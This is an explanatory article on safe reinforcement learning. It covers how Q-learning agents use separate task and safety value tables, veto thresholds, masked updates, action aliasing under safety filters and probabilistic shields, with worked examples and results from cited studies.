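# Separate Task and Safety Value Tables in Q-Learning

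## Background: Q-learning with a task table and a safety table

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of its simplest methods. The agent keeps a table with one number for each pair of situation and action, which estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action in that situation. Some agents keep a second table of the same shape that estimates harm instead. When choosing an action, the agent uses the harm estimates to rule out dangerous actions or make them less likely, but it doesn't include these estimates in the reward.

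A chemical plant illustrates why one might keep task and safety values separate. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, consider a plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure exceeds some limit. The plant's yield is a natural reward, but they think the same number should not also reflect the harm of an explosion, at least where human lives are at stake. The operators also could not tell from a single combined number how probable an explosion is.

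### States, actions and the Q-learning update

The usual model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. The world then moves to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s,a), and the agent receives a reward r, which is a number. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, with π(a | s) the probability of taking a in s. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent tries to make the expected value of this sum, the return, as large as possible:

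r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

For a given policy, Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes a in s and follows the policy from then on. An agent that had these values for the best policy would only need to look along the row for its current state and take the action with the largest entry. Q-learning estimates them from experience, without any model of the transition probabilities. After each step the agent changes one entry:

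Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) ]

The term r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) is a fresh estimate that adds the reward just received to the best entry in the next state's row, discounted by γ. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate. Suppose the old entry is 4, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 10, and γ is 0.9. The fresh estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and with α = 0.1 the entry rises from 4 to 4.6.

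Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries converge to the correct values with probability 1 under certain conditions. The table must have a separate entry for each pair of state and action, the rewards must be bounded, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must also shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Watkins and Dayan also sketched the proof for γ = 1, where later rewards count in full. This proof holds if every run eventually reaches an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. The safety table depends on this undiscounted case.

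### A cost signal and a second table

To learn about harm, the agent needs something to learn from. This is the cost c, a second number that arrives at each step beside the reward and marks harm or a broken constraint. The agent can learn expected future cost in the same way as it learns expected reward. From here on Q_task is the task table, which the agent updates by the formula above, and Q_safe is the safety table:

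Q_safe(s,a) ← Q_safe(s,a) + α [ c + γ_c min_b Q_safe(s′,b) − Q_safe(s,a) ]

Here γ_c is the discount factor for costs, which need not equal γ. The update uses a minimum instead of a maximum because lower cost is better. The table therefore values each action as if the agent will then follow the minimum-cost policy, which ignores the task and keeps future cost as low as possible. Assuming a different later policy would give different values. Westley and Rens (2025), in *A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space*, describe a table with this kind of update. Its cost measures how far the probability of breaking each constraint exceeds the designer's tolerance for it.

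A simpler choice of cost turns the entries into probabilities. If harm ends the run, c is 1 at that final event and 0 at every other step, and γ_c = 1, then the total cost of a run is 1 if it ends in harm and 0 otherwise. Because the total is always 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that it is 1, which is the probability of harm. Q_safe(s,a) therefore converges to the probability that harm follows when the agent takes a in s and then follows the policy on which the table's updates are based.

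Geibel and Wysotzki prove this in a short proposition. They add an absorbing state after the end of every run and assign the cost of 1 to the step from the harmful state into it, so that the harmful state itself also gets the correct risk of 1.

Suppose a path is icy on one trip in five, and an agent that meets ice falls half the time. The safety table's entry for continuing across the ice is 0.5, and its entry for continuing along a dry path is 0. The entry for setting out is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1. During learning, every icy trip moves that entry towards 0.5 whether or not the agent falls, because the update uses the next state's entry rather than the eventual outcome.

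The entry can't be read as a probability if harm can happen more than once in a run. It is then the expected number of harmful events, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers limit the expected number because the probability of at least one failure is hard to constrain directly, and the inequality makes this limit a conservative substitute. A discount factor below 1 pushes the entry toward underestimating risk, because it gives less weight to harm further in the future.

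### The simplest two-table agent

With both tables in hand, the agent needs a rule for using them. The simplest one has a threshold δ, the largest predicted cost that the designer will accept for a single choice. Each time the agent arrives in a new state, it goes through these steps:

1. Observe the new state s′, and the reward r and cost c that the last action brought.
2. Update Q_task and Q_safe for the last state and action.
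3. Discard every action b for which Q_safe(s′,b) is greater than δ.
4. Take the remaining action with the highest Q_task(s′,b).

If the veto in step 3 removes every action, the agent needs a fallback, such as the action with the lowest entry in the safety table. During learning, the agent must also sometimes depart from step 4 and try another action. The convergence theorem requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which is hard to reconcile with the veto. An agent that applies the veto strictly from the start stops trying the vetoed actions, so if a few unlucky trips have pushed an entry too high, it stays too high.

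For example, an agent that has finished learning might have three options at the start of a journey. A short route has an expected reward of 10 and a 0.1 probability of harm, a long route has an expected reward of 6 and no harm, and waiting has a reward of 0 and no harm. The threshold is 0.05.

| Action | Q_task | Q_safe | At threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 0.1 | vetoed |
| Long route | 6 | 0 | chosen |
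| Wait | 0 | 0 | allowed |

The agent takes the long route. It would take the short route if it used only the task table, and it would have no reason to move if it used only the safety table, since waiting is exactly as safe as the long route. If the designer raises the threshold to 0.1 or more, the short route is allowed and the agent takes it. If someone closes the long route instead, the agent waits, however large the reward at the end of the short route.

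The rule ignores differences in risk below the threshold and ignores reward above it. For example, an action with a predicted cost of 0.049, just below the threshold, beats a perfectly safe one if its task value is even slightly higher.

### Constrained MDPs

Most research on safe reinforcement learning starts from a related problem, the constrained MDP, which asks for the most reward with expected total cost kept under a limit. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π from the start of a run, J_c(π) its expected total cost, and d the limit, the problem is:

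maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces this framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The framework allows several costs, each with its own limit. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can solve these problems exactly when the transition probabilities are known and there are few states.

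The two-table agent does not in general solve this problem, because it applies the threshold δ to every action in every state, while the limit d applies only to the average over whole runs from the start. On the journey above, with d = 0.05, the best policy chooses each route with probability 0.5. Its probability of harm is half of 0.1, or exactly 0.05, and its expected reward is 8, halfway between 10 and 6, while the two-table agent gets 6.

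Kushwaha and colleagues mention such randomised policies for problems with several constraints, but the journey needs one even with a single constraint. Geibel and Wysotzki cite a theorem by Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz that limits how much randomness is needed. If a problem has one constraint, a fixed starting state and the same discount factor for reward and cost, some best policy randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions there.

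The veto gives up 2 units of reward unnecessarily if the designer meant 0.05 as a limit on the average risk across journeys. But if no single journey may carry more than a 5 per cent risk, the coin toss is unacceptable, because half the time it sends the agent down a road with a 10 per cent risk. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) make a similar but broader criticism of constrained MDPs in *RECREG*. They point out that a limit that holds only in expectation does not guarantee that unsafe events never occur, and they consider the framework often inappropriate where safety is critical.

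### Blocking, ranking and reweighting

The agent in the example blocks any action over the threshold. Two common ways to do this are action masking, in which the agent chooses only from the actions that pass the test, and action replacement, in which it proposes any action and a separate check swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe one. The terms come from *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), which surveys checks that engineers verify against a model of the system. Researchers also use both methods with learned estimates of harm. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) use masking in *Learning to be Safe*. Their safety critic, a neural network in place of the safety table, predicts the probability of future failure, and the agent gives zero probability to every action whose prediction is over the threshold. Goodall and Belardinelli use replacement,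 with a backup policy that supplies the safe action.

Ranking keeps all the actions but compares them on safety first. In a thresholded lexicographic ordering, the agent checks which actions meet the safety threshold, then compares task values only among those. On the journey, this again selects the long route. If no action meets the threshold, ranking still puts the least dangerous action first, whereas blocking leaves no actions to choose from.

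The remaining option is to reweight, so that predicted harm counts against an action without excluding it. Westley and Rens describe one such rule, from earlier work by Nana, in which the agent takes the action with the highest Q_task(s,a) − βQ_safe(s,a). With β = 50, the short route scores 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent takes the long route, which scores 6. With β = 30, the short route scores 7 and the agent takes it. Other versions lower the probability of choosing a risky action instead of lowering its score. These rules look much like a penalty in the reward, but the subtraction happens when the agent chooses an action and leaves both tables unchanged.

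### Early history

Learning several values side by side goes back at least to *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998). In their example, a hungry ass stands midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, a thief may take the other, and since it cannot bear to lose either, it never moves and starves. Gábor and colleagues propose that the ass should first secure enough food to stay alive and only then minimize the number of stolen plates. The example is not about safety in the modern sense.

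To express this, they replace the single reward with a list of two numbers, one for food and one for thefts, and compute the long-run value of each separately. They cap the food value at the amount needed for survival, so every policy that keeps the ass alive gets the same food value and the number of thefts decides between them. Without the cap, thefts would rarely matter, because two policies seldom tie exactly on food. In a 2004 revision of the paper, they thank Peter Geibel for finding a problem in the constrained part of the theory, which needed repair.

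In their 2005 paper, Geibel and Wysotzki define risk as the probability of ever entering an error state, meaning a dangerous or undesirable state that ends the run. They learn this risk alongside the value, with its own Q-learning update, and combine the two estimates with a weighting rule rather than a veto. One of their tests, a six-by-six grid, is small enough to store both estimates in tables. The grid has error states along two edges and two goals, one of them right next to error states, and the agent slips in an unintended direction on 21 per cent of moves.

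The policy with the highest value averaged 0.46 across the grid, about 4 per cent more than the 0.442 averaged by the policy with the lowest risk, but two more squares exceeded the acceptable risk of 0.13 under the first policy. Geibel and Wysotzki then studied a larger problem, a feed tank upstream of a distillation column. There the reward measured how close the outflow stayed to its target, and the risk was the probability that the tank's level or chemical concentrations would leave their permitted ranges.

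## What the two tables predict and which later actions they assume

Each table values the present action based on an assumed later policy, a rule for choosing the actions that follow. The meaning of the safety table's entries depends on which policy is assumed. If the two tables are based on different later policies, the agent can also pursue a reward that the veto prevents it from collecting.

### Three updates for the safety table

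One formula covers three choices for the safety table:

Q_safe(s,a) ← Q_safe(s,a) + α [ c + γ_c Q_safe(s′,b\*) − Q_safe(s,a) ]

Here b\* is the action that the assumed later policy takes in the next state s′. The minimum-cost policy takes the action with the lowest entry in the safety table. The task policy takes the action with the highest task value, regardless of its predicted cost. With the veto applied, the task policy takes the action with the highest task value among those whose predicted cost is within the threshold.

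Suppose a delivery robot is about to drive onto a ramp. Driving onto it is harmless in itself. Once there, the robot can go fast, for a reward of 10 and a 0.3 probability of harm; go slowly, for a reward of 8 and a 0.04 probability of harm; or back out, with no reward and no risk. The threshold is 0.05, and costs are undiscounted.

| Assumed later policy | b\* on the ramp | Q_safe for driving on | At threshold 0.05 |
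|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-cost policy | back out | 0 | allowed |
| Task policy | go fast | 0.3 | vetoed |
| Task policy under the veto | go slowly | 0.04 | allowed |

The minimum-cost entry is the lowest probability of harm that the robot can still achieve after driving on, though the robot may not take the actions that achieve it. The task-policy entry is the probability of harm if the robot pursued the task with no veto. The actual risk is 0.04 because the veto removes the fast option on the ramp, so the robot goes slowly there.

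The minimum-cost entry is only slightly too low here, but it can be much too low in other cases. Suppose the ramp has 20 sections, each with a 0.04 probability of harm, and the robot can safely stop for good before any of them. The minimum-cost table gives every move an entry of 0.04, because the entry is the probability of harm if the robot stops right after that move. Every move passes the threshold, so the robot never stops, and its probability of harm over the whole ramp is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 0.56.

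Assuming that later actions follow the task policy overestimates the risk, because it includes risks that the veto would prevent. The error is worst early in learning, when the task policy still makes many mistakes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the agent to a learner driver who runs off narrow roads several times and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. The learner then avoids them and never gets the practice that would correct this belief. In the same way, the veto keeps the agent out of the states where better behaviour would lower the risk estimates.

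It seems natural for the safety table to assume that later actions follow the vetoed policy. If its entries converge, they equal the agent's actual risk, so whenever the veto leaves an action available, the risk over the rest of the run is at most the threshold. On the 20-section ramp, the second-to-last move has an entry of 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.04, or about 0.078, so the veto blocks it.

However, the safety table's entries may not converge, because they now depend on the veto, which in turn depends on them. A tiny change that moves one entry across the threshold can change b\* and shift many other entries at once. Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof does not cover this kind of update. The minimum-cost table avoids this problem because its update uses neither the task table nor the threshold.

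### Discounting and distant harm

Safety critics often use a discount factor γ_c below 1, which makes distant harm look small. If γ_c is 0.95 and an action makes harm certain in 50 steps, its entry in the safety table is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, so the action is allowed when the threshold is 0.1.

The entry rises as the harm gets closer and first exceeds 0.1 when the harm is 44 steps away. By then the agent may no longer be able to escape. With γ_c = 0.99, the entry at 50 steps is about 0.6, and certain harm falls below the 0.1 threshold only if it is at least 230 steps away.

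Discounting at 0.95 amounts to assuming that every step carries a 5 per cent chance that the run will end harmlessly. This may be reasonable for a machine that someone might switch off at any time, but otherwise it understates the probability of later harm. Discounting also mixes delay with probability. An action with a 7.7 per cent chance of immediate harm has the same entry as one that makes harm certain in 50 steps, although a designer might want to treat them very differently.

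### Avoiding dead ends

Zhang and colleagues' method addresses both the excessive caution of the task policy and the effect of discounting. They started from Recovery RL, an earlier method in which a safety critic for the task policy determines when a separate recovery policy takes over. They kept the recovery policy but trained the safety critic to predict outcomes under that policy, which minimises future cost regardless of the task. The critic therefore serves as a minimum-cost table. Its optimism is partly justified because the recovery policy does take over whenever the veto rejects a proposal.

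Zhang and colleagues prove that this change never shrinks the set of policies the agent may explore. For any state and action, the expected cost under the minimum-cost policy is no higher than under the task policy, so any action that passes the threshold under the task policy also passes under the minimum-cost policy. The proof applies to exact values, which trained networks only approximate.

They also show how to choose a threshold that allows for discounting and keeps the agent out of dead ends, the states from which harm is certain whatever the agent does. Suppose the world is deterministic and harm arrives within H steps of entering any dead end. The minimum-cost value is then 0 in every safe state and at least γ_c^(H−1) in every dead end. An action's entry is discounted by one more step, so it is at least γ_c^H if the action leads into a dead end and 0 if it leads to a safe state.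 An agent that vetoes every action whose entry is γ_c^H or more therefore never enters a dead end and loses no safe action.

With γ_c = 0.95 and H = 50, this threshold is 0.077, low enough to catch the action that passed at 0.1. The guarantee fails when outcomes are random. An action with an even chance of leading into the same dead end has an entry of about 0.038, so it passes. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold low to allow for such uncertainty, but this gives no guarantee.

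The researchers tested the method in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot navigation tasks, and ended each episode at the first violation. Before the robots began learning the task, they trained the safety critic and recovery policy on two million recorded steps, half from an ordinary agent's training and half from random actions. They adjusted the thresholds to make their method and Recovery RL similarly safe. The table gives the results of 500 test episodes per task.

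| Task | Return, Recovery RL | Return, Zhang and colleagues | Violation rate, Recovery RL | Violation rate, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| DynamicEnv | 7.5 | 20.8 | 0% | 1.8% |
| PointGoal1 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| CarGoal1 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 22% | 4.8% |

The return rose sharply on three of the five tasks. On CarGoal1 the violation rate also doubled, so some of the gain there may come from taking more risk. But on PointGoal1 the robot earned a much higher return with fewer violations.

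A second test attached each safety critic to a policy that an ordinary agent had learned without a veto. On PointGoal1, Recovery RL's critic overrode 55 per cent of the actions, but 12 per cent of episodes still ended in a violation. The new critic overrode 28 per cent of the actions, no episode ended in a violation, and the robot earned about twice as much reward.

The assumed later policy explains only part of this improvement. Recovery RL kept adjusting its critic while the agent learned the task. Zhang and colleagues froze theirs, so the agent learned in a more stable environment. They also tested a version of Recovery RL that plans safe behaviour over many steps but has no safeguard against misjudging actions missing from the recorded data. It was much less cautious than the original but still overrode many actions and earned little reward.

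### When the task table and the safety table disagree

The ordinary Q-learning update takes the maximum over all actions in the next state, so it assumes that the agent will always be free to do what is best for the task. The minimum-cost safety table instead assumes that the agent will always do what is safest. The agent may be able to achieve either table's prediction on its own, but it can't achieve both together.

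Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, a and b, with zero tolerance for cost and no discounting. Action b gives a reward of 4, has no cost and ends the run. Action a has no immediate reward or cost but leads to a state with two actions, x and y. Action x gives a reward of 10 at a cost of 1, while y has no reward or cost.

| Action | Q_task, ordinary update | Q_safe, minimum-cost policy | Q_task, masked update |
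|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| x | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary task table values a at 10 because x could follow, while the safety table values it at 0 because y could follow. Action a passes the veto and has the higher task value, so the agent takes it. In the next state the veto removes x, so the agent has to take y and earns nothing, although it could have earned 4.

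Repeating the experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent takes y each time and updates only the entry for y. The entry for x stays at 10 and keeps the value of a high.

Training the safety table to predict the cost of following the task policy would avoid the problem in this case. Action a would have a predicted cost of 1, so the veto would block it and the agent would take b. But if y gave a reward of 5, the best safe plan would be a followed by y, and the veto would still block a.

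### Masked updates

A masked update corrects the task table directly. Its maximum runs only over actions that the veto will leave available in the next state:

Q_task(s,a) ← Q_task(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q_task(s′,b) − Q_task(s,a) ], with the maximum over actions b for which Q_safe(s′,b) ≤ δ

In the example, only y counts in the state after a, so a is worth 0 and the agent takes b. If y gave a reward of 5, a would be worth 5 and the agent would correctly take it. The entry for x is still 10 in both cases, but it no longer affects any earlier decision. If the veto removes every action in s′, the update must use the value of the agent's fallback action.

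Krasowski and colleagues describe this update for deep Q-networks, which replace the task table with a neural network. Their checks use a model of the system rather than learning, so the mask never changes. Masked Q-learning is then ordinary Q-learning in a problem with fewer actions, and the usual convergence theory applies.

A mask computed from a learned safety table changes as the table changes. If the table predicts minimum cost, its entries converge, and none of their final values lies exactly on the threshold, then every entry eventually stays on the correct side of the threshold. The mask then stops changing, so the task table can converge too. This argument requires the agent to keep learning about vetoed actions. It fails if the safety table predicts cost under the vetoed task policy, because each table then depends on the other and neither can settle first.

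### The same problem when values are added

Research on this mismatch predates research on safety critics. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) studied an agent made of several learners, each with its own reward and Q-values. A central arbitrator adds up the learners' Q-values for each action and picks the action with the largest sum. They found that the agent behaves suboptimally when each learner uses Q-learning, but optimally when each uses Sarsa.

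Sarsa is a variant of Q-learning that replaces the maximum with the entry for the action the agent actually takes next:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

All the learners then estimate the value of the same later behaviour, which the arbitrator chooses. For any one policy, the expected total of several rewards is the sum of their expectations, so the sum of the Q-values is the correct value of that policy. With Q-learning, each learner instead assumes that it will get its own preferred action next, so the sum of their maxima can exceed what any single policy could achieve.

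The same thing happens in the example if the agent subtracts 20 times the predicted cost from the task value instead of using a veto. With separately optimised tables, a scores 10 − 20 × 0 = 10 and beats b, which scores 4. In the next state, x scores 10 − 20 = −10, so the agent takes y. If both tables instead assume that the agent follows a with y, as it actually would, then a scores 0 and the agent takes b.

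Russell and Zimdars' optimality result applies to agents that add the values from their tables, so it does not cover an agent that uses a veto, which is a threshold test. The problem they identified can still arise, because a choice based on two tables can go wrong whenever the tables assume different later actions.

### Crediting the proposed or the executed action

Action masking leaves no doubt about which action produced the result, but with action replacement the executed action may differ from the proposed one, so the designer has to decide which to credit. Krasowski and colleagues list four options: the agent can credit the proposed action, credit the proposed action but subtract a penalty when the check intervened, credit the executed action, or learn from both the penalised proposal and the executed action.

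Crediting the reward to the proposed action removes the mismatch without a masked update. When the agent in the example proposes x, the check executes y instead, and the agent records a reward of 0 for x. The entry for x falls to 0, followed by the entry for a, and the agent learns to take b. The agent has learned the values for a world where x has the same effect as y. If it credits the reward to y instead, the entry for x stays at 10 and the mismatch remains unless the update is masked.

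Zhang and colleagues credit the reward to the proposed action, even when it is vetoed, so that the task policy learns from reward alone to stop proposing such actions. Vetoed proposals usually lead to little reward because the recovery policy ignores the task.

This choice causes a different problem when actions are continuous. A steering angle can take infinitely many values, so the agent can't search a row of the table for the largest entry. Actor-critic methods instead train two neural networks, a critic that estimates values and an actor that chooses actions. Many of them adjust the actor's output in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

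Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study safety checks that replace an unsafe proposed action with the nearest safe one. Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1 and only values up to 0.2 are safe. Proposals of 0.3, 0.6 and 1 all become 0.2, so they lead to the same reward and next state. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. An accurate critic gives every proposal above 0.2 the same value, so an actor that proposes 0.6 gets no gradient from the critic, even if −0.5 would be much better.

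A table avoids this problem because the agent compares all the entries in the row and so finds the better action wherever it is. A tie between aliased proposals is harmless because the proposals have the same result.

The alternative is to credit the executed action and treat the replacement as part of the actor. The training signal must then pass back through the calculation that finds the nearest safe action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable values are the same in both designs, but aliasing affects learning differently. When moving the proposal further outside the safe set doesn't change the nearest safe action, the signal in that direction is exactly zero, regardless of the critic's accuracy. A critic trained on proposals is flat in that direction only if it is accurate, so its errors may leave some slope for the actor to follow.

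Markgraf and colleagues compared the designs on four simulated control tasks, with seven training runs for each method. With TD3, an algorithm whose actor always gives the same action in the same state, crediting the proposed action was clearly better on three tasks: a quadrotor, an energy management system and navigation around obstacles. Building the replacement into the actor was slightly better on a pendulum, but several of its runs on the harder tasks never converged. The researchers also prove that both designs give identical updates for A2C, an algorithm with a randomised actor and a critic that values states instead of actions.

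A common remedy for aliasing subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. Proposals further outside the safe set then have lower values, which restores a slope towards the set. The penalty depends on the size of the correction rather than on harm, but it still changes what the agent optimises, and large penalty weights reduced performance on the pendulum. For the design that replaces unsafe actions inside the actor, Markgraf and colleagues suggest a separate critic that predicts future correction penalties. With this critic or a simpler remedy, that design matched or beat penalised learning from proposals on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

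### Measurements from 2026

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, found that aliasing can stop learning completely even when the agent credits rewards to the actions it proposed. Their safety filter corrects unsafe actions, using an approximately linear model of the system to predict whether an action would break a limit. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 4 of 10 training runs never learned the task. Those runs had returns between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others.

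In one of the stalled runs, the filter mapped 55 per cent of the action range to a single executed action. The critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run. A correction penalty with a weight of 0.3 rescued all four runs with no violations, whereas a weight of 1 rescued one of them only partly.

Crediting executed actions did not reliably fix the problem, because the actor then relies on the critic's estimates for unsafe proposals, which the critic has never trained on. Even with the correction penalty, 1 of 10 CartPole runs stalled at a return of 31, with a violation in 92 per cent of its episodes. On the other seven tasks, Kushwaha and Biron found little difference between the two ways of assigning credit. They chose the penalty weight on CartPole, where the problem appeared, so other tasks may need a different weight.

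The choice matters more if the designer plans to remove the filter after training. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) used a filter to prevent collisions while training simulated robots to share a space. Robots trained with the widely used soft actor-critic method collided in 98 per cent of episodes once the filter was removed. Because the filter had always corrected unsafe proposals, the critic had learned high values for them that reflected the corrected actions rather than the collisions the proposals would otherwise cause.

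Gadipudi and colleagues instead trained the robots only on executed safe actions, with a method that never searches for the proposal with the highest estimated value. This was not enough, because the filter had kept the robots away from near-collisions and the training data contained few examples of them. The researchers then generated near-collisions artificially and trained the robots to copy what the filter would do. After this training, teams of robots that sensed only their surroundings completed 1,800 simulated episodes without the filter and had no collisions. Versions that observed the whole scene still collided in up to 8.3 per cent of episodes in the most crowded setting.

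A correction penalty can also teach an agent to act safely without the filter, though less reliably. In Kushwaha and Biron's tests, agents trained with the penalty and then run without the filter were unsafe in at most 2.1 per cent of episodes on each quadrotor task, but in about 30 and 15 per cent on the two CartPole tasks.

### Does filtering reduce final performance?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues proved that blocking actions during training need not limit how good the agent can become, though researchers have often assumed that it does. Their paper, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, was presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They compare the filtered agent with the best policy that never causes harm, not with the best unrestricted policy.

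Their theorem concerns the largest set of states in which an agent can stay safe forever, regardless of random outcomes. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is in this set. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and stays the same, and that every training run starts inside the safe set. The transition probabilities and reward rule must also stay fixed, and rewards must be bounded and discounted.

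Under these assumptions, the agent never leaves the safe set during training. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter. If a learned policy is within ε of the best value achievable with the filter, then running it through the same filter also achieves a value within ε of the best achievable by any policy that never causes harm.

The last result holds because the filtered world offers the same choices as the original problem with only safe actions. The filter lets through only safe actions, and the agent can execute any safe action by proposing it.

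A correct minimum-cost safety table gives such a filter if the number of states is finite, costs are undiscounted, harm ends the run and the threshold is 0. An entry of 0 then means that the agent can still avoid harm with certainty. The optimism that misled the robot on the 20-section ramp is not a problem here, because actions that each have zero risk also have zero risk in total. The theorem does not cover positive thresholds, which allow small risks to add up.

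The agent must also learn with the filter in place. Adding a filter to an already trained policy can produce the mismatch in the example, where the agent heads for a reward it can't collect. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they attached their safety critic to policies trained without one. Episodes lasted much longer on average because fewer ended in a violation, but returns improved only slightly because the policies had learned to earn reward when no actions were blocked.

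Oh and colleagues tested two learned approximations to a perfect filter in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. One uses a learned safety value, much like a veto based on a safety critic. The other simulates the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and allows the action only if the simulated car stops safely. They trained a car to reach a goal in one task and to drive round a circle in another, with five runs for each method.

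The simulating filter had no violations in either task. The filter based on learned values had some, but fewer than either an ordinary agent whose episodes ended at a violation or Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard method for constrained MDPs. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the ordinary agent's final return. With the simulating filter, the car learned the circle task considerably faster, probably because high speeds near the wall would otherwise have led to many collisions. The filter did little to speed up learning on the goal task, where the direct route is often safe anyway.

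These experiments support the theorem for filters that are close to perfect, but a filter that blocks many safe actions can greatly reduce the return. Kushwaha and Biron tested a simulated two-legged walker with a speed limit, first with the safety margin from its training and then with margins large enough to pass a statistical safety test. The larger margins reduced the share of unsafe episodes from about 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but the average return fell from 2,546 to 318, largely because the walker moved slowly. The walker had learned with the smaller margin, so some of the loss may come from changing the filter after training.

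## Blocking actions whose predicted cost is too high

The designer of a veto has to decide how to set the threshold, which actions the agent may try while exploring, and what the agent should do when the veto blocks every action. These choices can matter as much as the accuracy of the safety table.

### The veto step by step

On reaching a state s, the agent reads the row for s in the safety table and forms the allowed set:

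allowed(s) = {a : Q_safe(s,a) ≤ δ}

Suppose a robot has to cross a busy workshop and the threshold is 0.05.

| Action | Q_task | Q_safe | At threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | allowed |
| Go round the edge | 5 | 0.01 | allowed |
| Squeeze past the bench | 6 | 0.05 | chosen |
| Cut through the middle | 9 | 0.2 | vetoed |

Most of the time the robot takes the allowed action with the highest task value. With a small probability ε, it explores by taking a random action instead. If the random action comes only from the allowed set, the robot never cuts through the middle, so the entry of 0.2 never changes, even if it is wrong. If the random action can be any of the four and ε is 0.1, the robot cuts through on 2.5 per cent of its visits, which adds 0.025 × 0.2 = 0.005 to the risk of each visit.

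Westley and Rens's agent can explore only within the allowed set because it has its safety estimates before it starts on the task. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study an agent that has to learn the task and its safety estimates at the same time. It estimates the transition probabilities from its own experience and periodically recomputes the veto from them. Early on, the veto can't distinguish actions known to be dangerous from ones the agent has hardly tried, so it may permanently block harmless parts of the world. Brorholt and colleagues saw this happen in practice, so they accept some extra harm during training and let the agent explore among all actions, with ε = 0.05.

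### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold may leave no action at all in a dangerous state. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one available. A shield is a check that blocks unsafe actions, usually one that engineers compute from a model of the world. In the notation used here, their shield allows an action a in state s if

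ρ · Q_safe(s,a) ≤ min_b Q_safe(s,b)

The factor ρ (δ in the paper) lies between 0 and 1. At ρ = 1 the agent can take only the safest actions, and at ρ = 0 it can take any action. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent always has at least one action available.

Another relative rule allows every action whose predicted cost is within a fixed margin of the lowest. The table compares the three rules in states with two actions each.

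| Predicted costs | Fixed threshold 0.05 | Ratio, ρ = 0.5 | Margin 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.001 | both pass | only the first | both pass |
| 0.02 and 0.05 | both pass | only the first | both pass |
| 0.4 and 0.7 | neither passes | both pass | only the first |

The ratio rule is strictest where there is least danger. If one action has no risk, the rule blocks every action that has any. In the dangerous state, it lets the agent add 30 percentage points of risk. Brorholt and colleagues combine the other two rules. Their agent applies a fixed threshold of 0.05, and if no action passes, it may choose any action within 0.01 of the safest.

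Jansen and colleagues compute the predicted costs with a model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities from a model. They first learn how the other moving agents behave, then compute the lowest achievable probability of harm over the next ten steps. They tested the shield on Pac-Man, a game in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. Over 300 training games, the shield raised the share of wins from 4 to 84 per cent in a small maze with one ghost, and from 4 to 40 per cent in a larger maze with two.

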